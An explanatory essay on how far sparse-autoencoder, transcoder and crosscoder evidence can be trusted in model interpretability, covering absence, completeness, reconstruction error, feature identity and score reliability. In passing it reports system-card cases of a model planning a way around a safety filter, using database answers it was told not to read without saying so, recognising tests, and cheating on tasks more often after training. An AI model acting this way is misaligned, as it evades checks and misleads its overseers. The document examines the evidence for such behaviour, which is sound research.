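Researchers can also easily overstate what an active latent shows about a model's attitude. In another case, a safety filter blocked a command and the model planned a way around it. Latents for policy violations and secrecy were active, but an activation verbaliser, a model trained to describe activations in words, described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the latents tracked the evasion of a check, but not a belief that evading it was wrong. Anthropic is less cautious in the summary of a later card, for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026), where it writes that its analyses indicate that the model "is aware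 that these actions are transgressive". A latent for rule-breaking can show that a model registers a breach, but more evidence is needed to show that the model counts the breach as a reason to stop.

Agreement between methods strengthens the claim that a representation exists, though its details may remain uncertain. Anthropic used both the verbaliser and a direction computed from contrasting prompts to look for signs that Mythos Preview represented a conversation as a test. The two methods agreed only weakly overall, but both clearly flagged some of the same transcripts, so it is fairly safe to claim that the model sometimes represents a conversation as a test. Anthropic's estimate that 7.6 per cent of turns in its audits showed such awareness is less secure, because it relies mainly on the verbaliser.

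### Absence

The Mythos Preview card also makes a claim about inactive features. The model had been told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While working on another problem, it wrote an overly broad search, and the answer appeared in the results. It then used the answer without saying so. Anthropic reports that "no concerning features were active" when the model wrote the search, and takes this as a sign that the search was an accident.

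Latents for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. This makes the earlier inactivity more informative, because the dictionary could detect something closely related in the same transcript. But the claim still covers only the latents in one dictionary that researchers had labelled as concerning. The model could have represented an intention to find the answer, and the dictionary could have missed it or split it among latents with innocuous labels.

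Lindsey and colleagues are similarly careful about interpreting missing latents. When Haiku writes rhyming couplets, latents for a possible rhyme, such as "rabbit", are often active before the line begins, and changing them changes the line. But the researchers found such latents in only about half of the poems they studied. They say that Haiku may not always plan ahead, or that their transcoder may lack latents for some of the planned words.

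A feature can also seem absent because a dictionary is too large. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them, but each latent responded to only some. Latents tended to be less general in larger transcoders, so a smaller one might have contained such a latent. The result shows that this dictionary has no general latent for saying "during", but it doesn't show that Haiku has no general mechanism for it.

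Even if a dictionary contains the right latent, that latent may miss some cases. Researchers would not see this from its label, because they write labels from texts on which a latent is active. To test for such gaps, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 texts that activated a latent and asked it to write ten more of the same kind. They defined the latent's sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activated it.

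They applied the test to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents whose labels predicted their activity well, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Flaws in the new texts did not explain these failures, since people who compared new texts that had not activated a latent with the original examples rated 79 per cent of them indistinguishable, close to the 83 per cent for real examples.

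Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents, but 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Latents in the larger SAEs therefore failed to activate on about one similar text in seven, on average. The true failure rate could be higher, because Tian and colleagues had to leave out rare latents and those that needed a long context, which were 79 per cent of the latents in the largest SAEs.

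Before claiming that something is absent, a researcher can run the dictionary on cases where it is known to be present and report how many the dictionary misses. Like the CMS Collaboration's result on quarks, the claim then rules out only the kinds of structure that the search could have detected.

### Completeness

Nobody has a full list of a language model's features, so *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) uses reconstruction as the best available substitute for a direct test of completeness. A dictionary that cannot rebuild the activations must be missing something. But good reconstruction does not guarantee that a dictionary has found the right features, as SynthSAEBench also shows. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' tests with planted features, four types of SAE each explained 71 per cent of the variation, but TopK SAEs recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three types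 only 7 to 9 per cent.

Ameisen and colleagues use error nodes to show what is missing from an attribution graph. These nodes contain the difference between the transcoder's output and the original model's. They affect later nodes but have no inputs of their own, so nobody can trace where their contribution came from. With the error nodes included, the graph is guaranteed to reproduce the model's output exactly, so the match is no evidence that the latents explain that output.

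Without the corrections, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model gave the same most likely next word as the original model on about half of the test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard, because the set left out any on which that model was more than 80 per cent confident.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores for individual graphs. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, with more weight given to influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the words of the prompt. In one example from the research model, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. The replacement score is lower because the untraced share grows with each step. If error nodes supply 20 per cent of the input at each of two successive steps, only 0.8 × 0.8, or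 64 per cent, of the influence can be traced to the prompt.

Researchers also prune the graphs to make them readable, which removes more of the computation. One graph had a completeness score of 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.70 with 55. The right size depends on how much detail a reader needs, but the score shows how much is lost at each size.

Neither score covers attention, because the method takes the model's attention patterns as given. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces its answer, "B", to the letter B in the question but does not explain how Haiku picked 1945 as the correct year. A graph could therefore have no error nodes and still leave out how the model chose its answer.

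Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small part of the model's mechanisms. They call their examples "existence proofs". They could not trace why Haiku refused a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling, for example, because nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes.

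### When a small error matters

The usual measure of what an SAE leaves out starts from the variation it explains, which *SharedSAE* (2026) defines as

variation explained = 1 − (sum of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (sum of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where *x̂* is the reconstruction of an activation *x*, and *x̄* is the average activation. Large numbers dominate this measure, whether or not they matter to the network. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 100 or −100, the second is 1 or −1, and the network's next word depends only on the second. An SAE that reproduces the first number perfectly and always sets the second to zero explains 99.99 per cent of the variation. It has also lost everything the network needed to choose the word.

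Real models come surprisingly close to this example. In many of them, a few positions in the activation take enormous values on certain words, and most of the variation lies along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that if this direction accounts for a share *w* of the variation, and the SAE reproduces it almost perfectly, then

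share unexplained overall ≈ (1 − w) × share unexplained outside that direction

In the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, *w* is about 0.999. Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of the variation in the model's activations overall, but left 33 per cent of the variation outside the dominant direction unexplained.

A more direct test is to replace the model's activations with the reconstruction and measure how much worse its predictions become. Researchers often report the result as

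loss recovered = (L_mean − L_SAE) / (L_mean − L_original)

where each *L* is the model's prediction loss, and *L*_mean is the loss when every activation is replaced by the average one. This score can also flatter an SAE, because the comparison with the average activation is so easy. If the original loss is 3, the loss with the average activation is 10 and the loss with the SAE is 3.35, the SAE has recovered 95 per cent. Yet in Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition, a rise of only 0.31 took a model back to less than a tenth of its training. Reporting the losses themselves avoids the problem.

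An average loss can still hide damage to a particular behaviour. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six SAEs trained at the same place in the language model Gemma-3 1B, examining how well the separate effects of latents add up to their joint effect on three behaviours, including copying text and matching verbs to their subjects. Reconstruction error was almost unrelated to mistakes about the direction of the joint effect, with correlations between −0.01 and −0.11. To explain one behaviour, a researcher therefore has to measure the remainder for that behaviour.

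A transcoder that reconstructs the output perfectly may still compute it differently from the model. Ameisen and colleagues checked for this by making the same change in the transcoder-based model and in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over later layers.

### Identity

After further training, a feature may keep the same direction, respond to the same texts or have the same effect on the output. It may do only some of these, so researchers who call it "the same" need to say in what sense.

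Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with the base model it was trained from, and tried to trace changes that arose during the later training, including more frequent cheating on tasks, to particular features. The researchers found that the effects of individual features often changed during training. A feature that had become more active might therefore also have a different effect, so its activity alone could not explain the change in behaviour.

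To compare two models directly, researchers can train a crosscoder, an SAE that describes both models with one shared list of latents. Each latent has the same strength in both models but a separate direction in each. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) sorts the latents by the lengths of these directions:

R = ‖d_base‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_tuned‖)

A value near 0.5 suggests that both models have the feature. A value near 0 suggests that only the tuned model has it, because the latent contributes almost nothing to the base model's activations.

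The second inference is often wrong. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) examines latents that seem to exist only in a model trained for chat. The base model may represent the same concept, but the crosscoder may describe it there with other latents. In a crosscoder with an ordinary sparsity penalty, most of the apparently chat-only latents had this kind of problem. A crosscoder is less prone to it if it instead keeps only the largest strengths across a batch of inputs, with a fixed average number per input.

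Crosscoders can also exaggerate how much two models share. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) finds this effect with the standard training objective when comparing two models with different architectures. A claim that a feature is "new in the chat model" or "shared by both models" can therefore reflect the method, and is safer if it holds under more than one training objective.

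Developers rely on an identity claim whenever they study one version of a model and release another. Anthropic analysed early versions of Mythos Preview, and warns that their behaviour may not fully represent the final version's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses a different technique, which describes activations in words without a dictionary of latents. All of those activations also came from an early version. The findings apply to the released model only if the relevant representations remained after the rest of its training.

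### How far to trust the scores

In his audit of the scores used to judge SAEs, Chanin also measured how much the scores vary by chance. He ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the test's random seed. For some of these tests, the table shows the average result and the smallest difference between two single runs that is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
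|---|---|---|
| Classifying texts with five latents (113 datasets) | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| How well labels predict activity | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious Correlation Removal, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For the last score, chance could account for a difference almost as large as the score itself.

Chanin also trained four variants of one SAE design, with three seeds each. The variants could be told apart with confidence on only seven of 34 scores, and four of those seven measured reconstruction, which can hide the losses described above. On several of the other 27 scores, a different variant did best with each seed. A researcher who trained each variant once could have published any of these results as an improvement.

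Ranking latents by importance has a similar weakness. Researchers often concentrate on the latents whose removal most damages a model's predictions. In GPT-2 and four other models, Delisle and Tan found that about 44 to 48 of the top 50 did not reappear when they trained the SAE with another seed, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Each run rebuilt the dominant direction from a different set of latents, and removing any one of them upset the balance among the rest. When Delisle and Tan removed that direction before training and restored it afterwards, at least 73 per cent of the top 50 reappeared in the affected models.

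### What to report

These problems suggest what a report of a decomposition should contain. The table lists the main items, with Delisle and Tan's original SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B as an example.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What was decomposed | The model and its version, the layers, and whether the method splits activations or weights | Activations from the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B |
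| Method and settings | The type of method, dictionary size, number of active latents, penalties and seeds | TopK SAEs with four times as many latents as the activation has numbers, 64 of them active at a time |
| Data | The texts used for training, labelling and testing | 5 million tokens from Wikipedia articles |
| Remainder | What is missing from the activations and from the model's predictions, and what the method leaves out altogether | 0.04% of the variation overall, but 33% outside the dominant direction |
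| Changes of settings | Which results survived other seeds, sizes, data or methods, and which did not | Only 6% of the 50 most important latents reappeared with another seed |

The last two rows matter most in this example. A reader who saw only the 99.96 per cent figure and a list of the 50 most important latents would probably think the list described Qwen, although nearly all of the latents on it would have been different after another training run.
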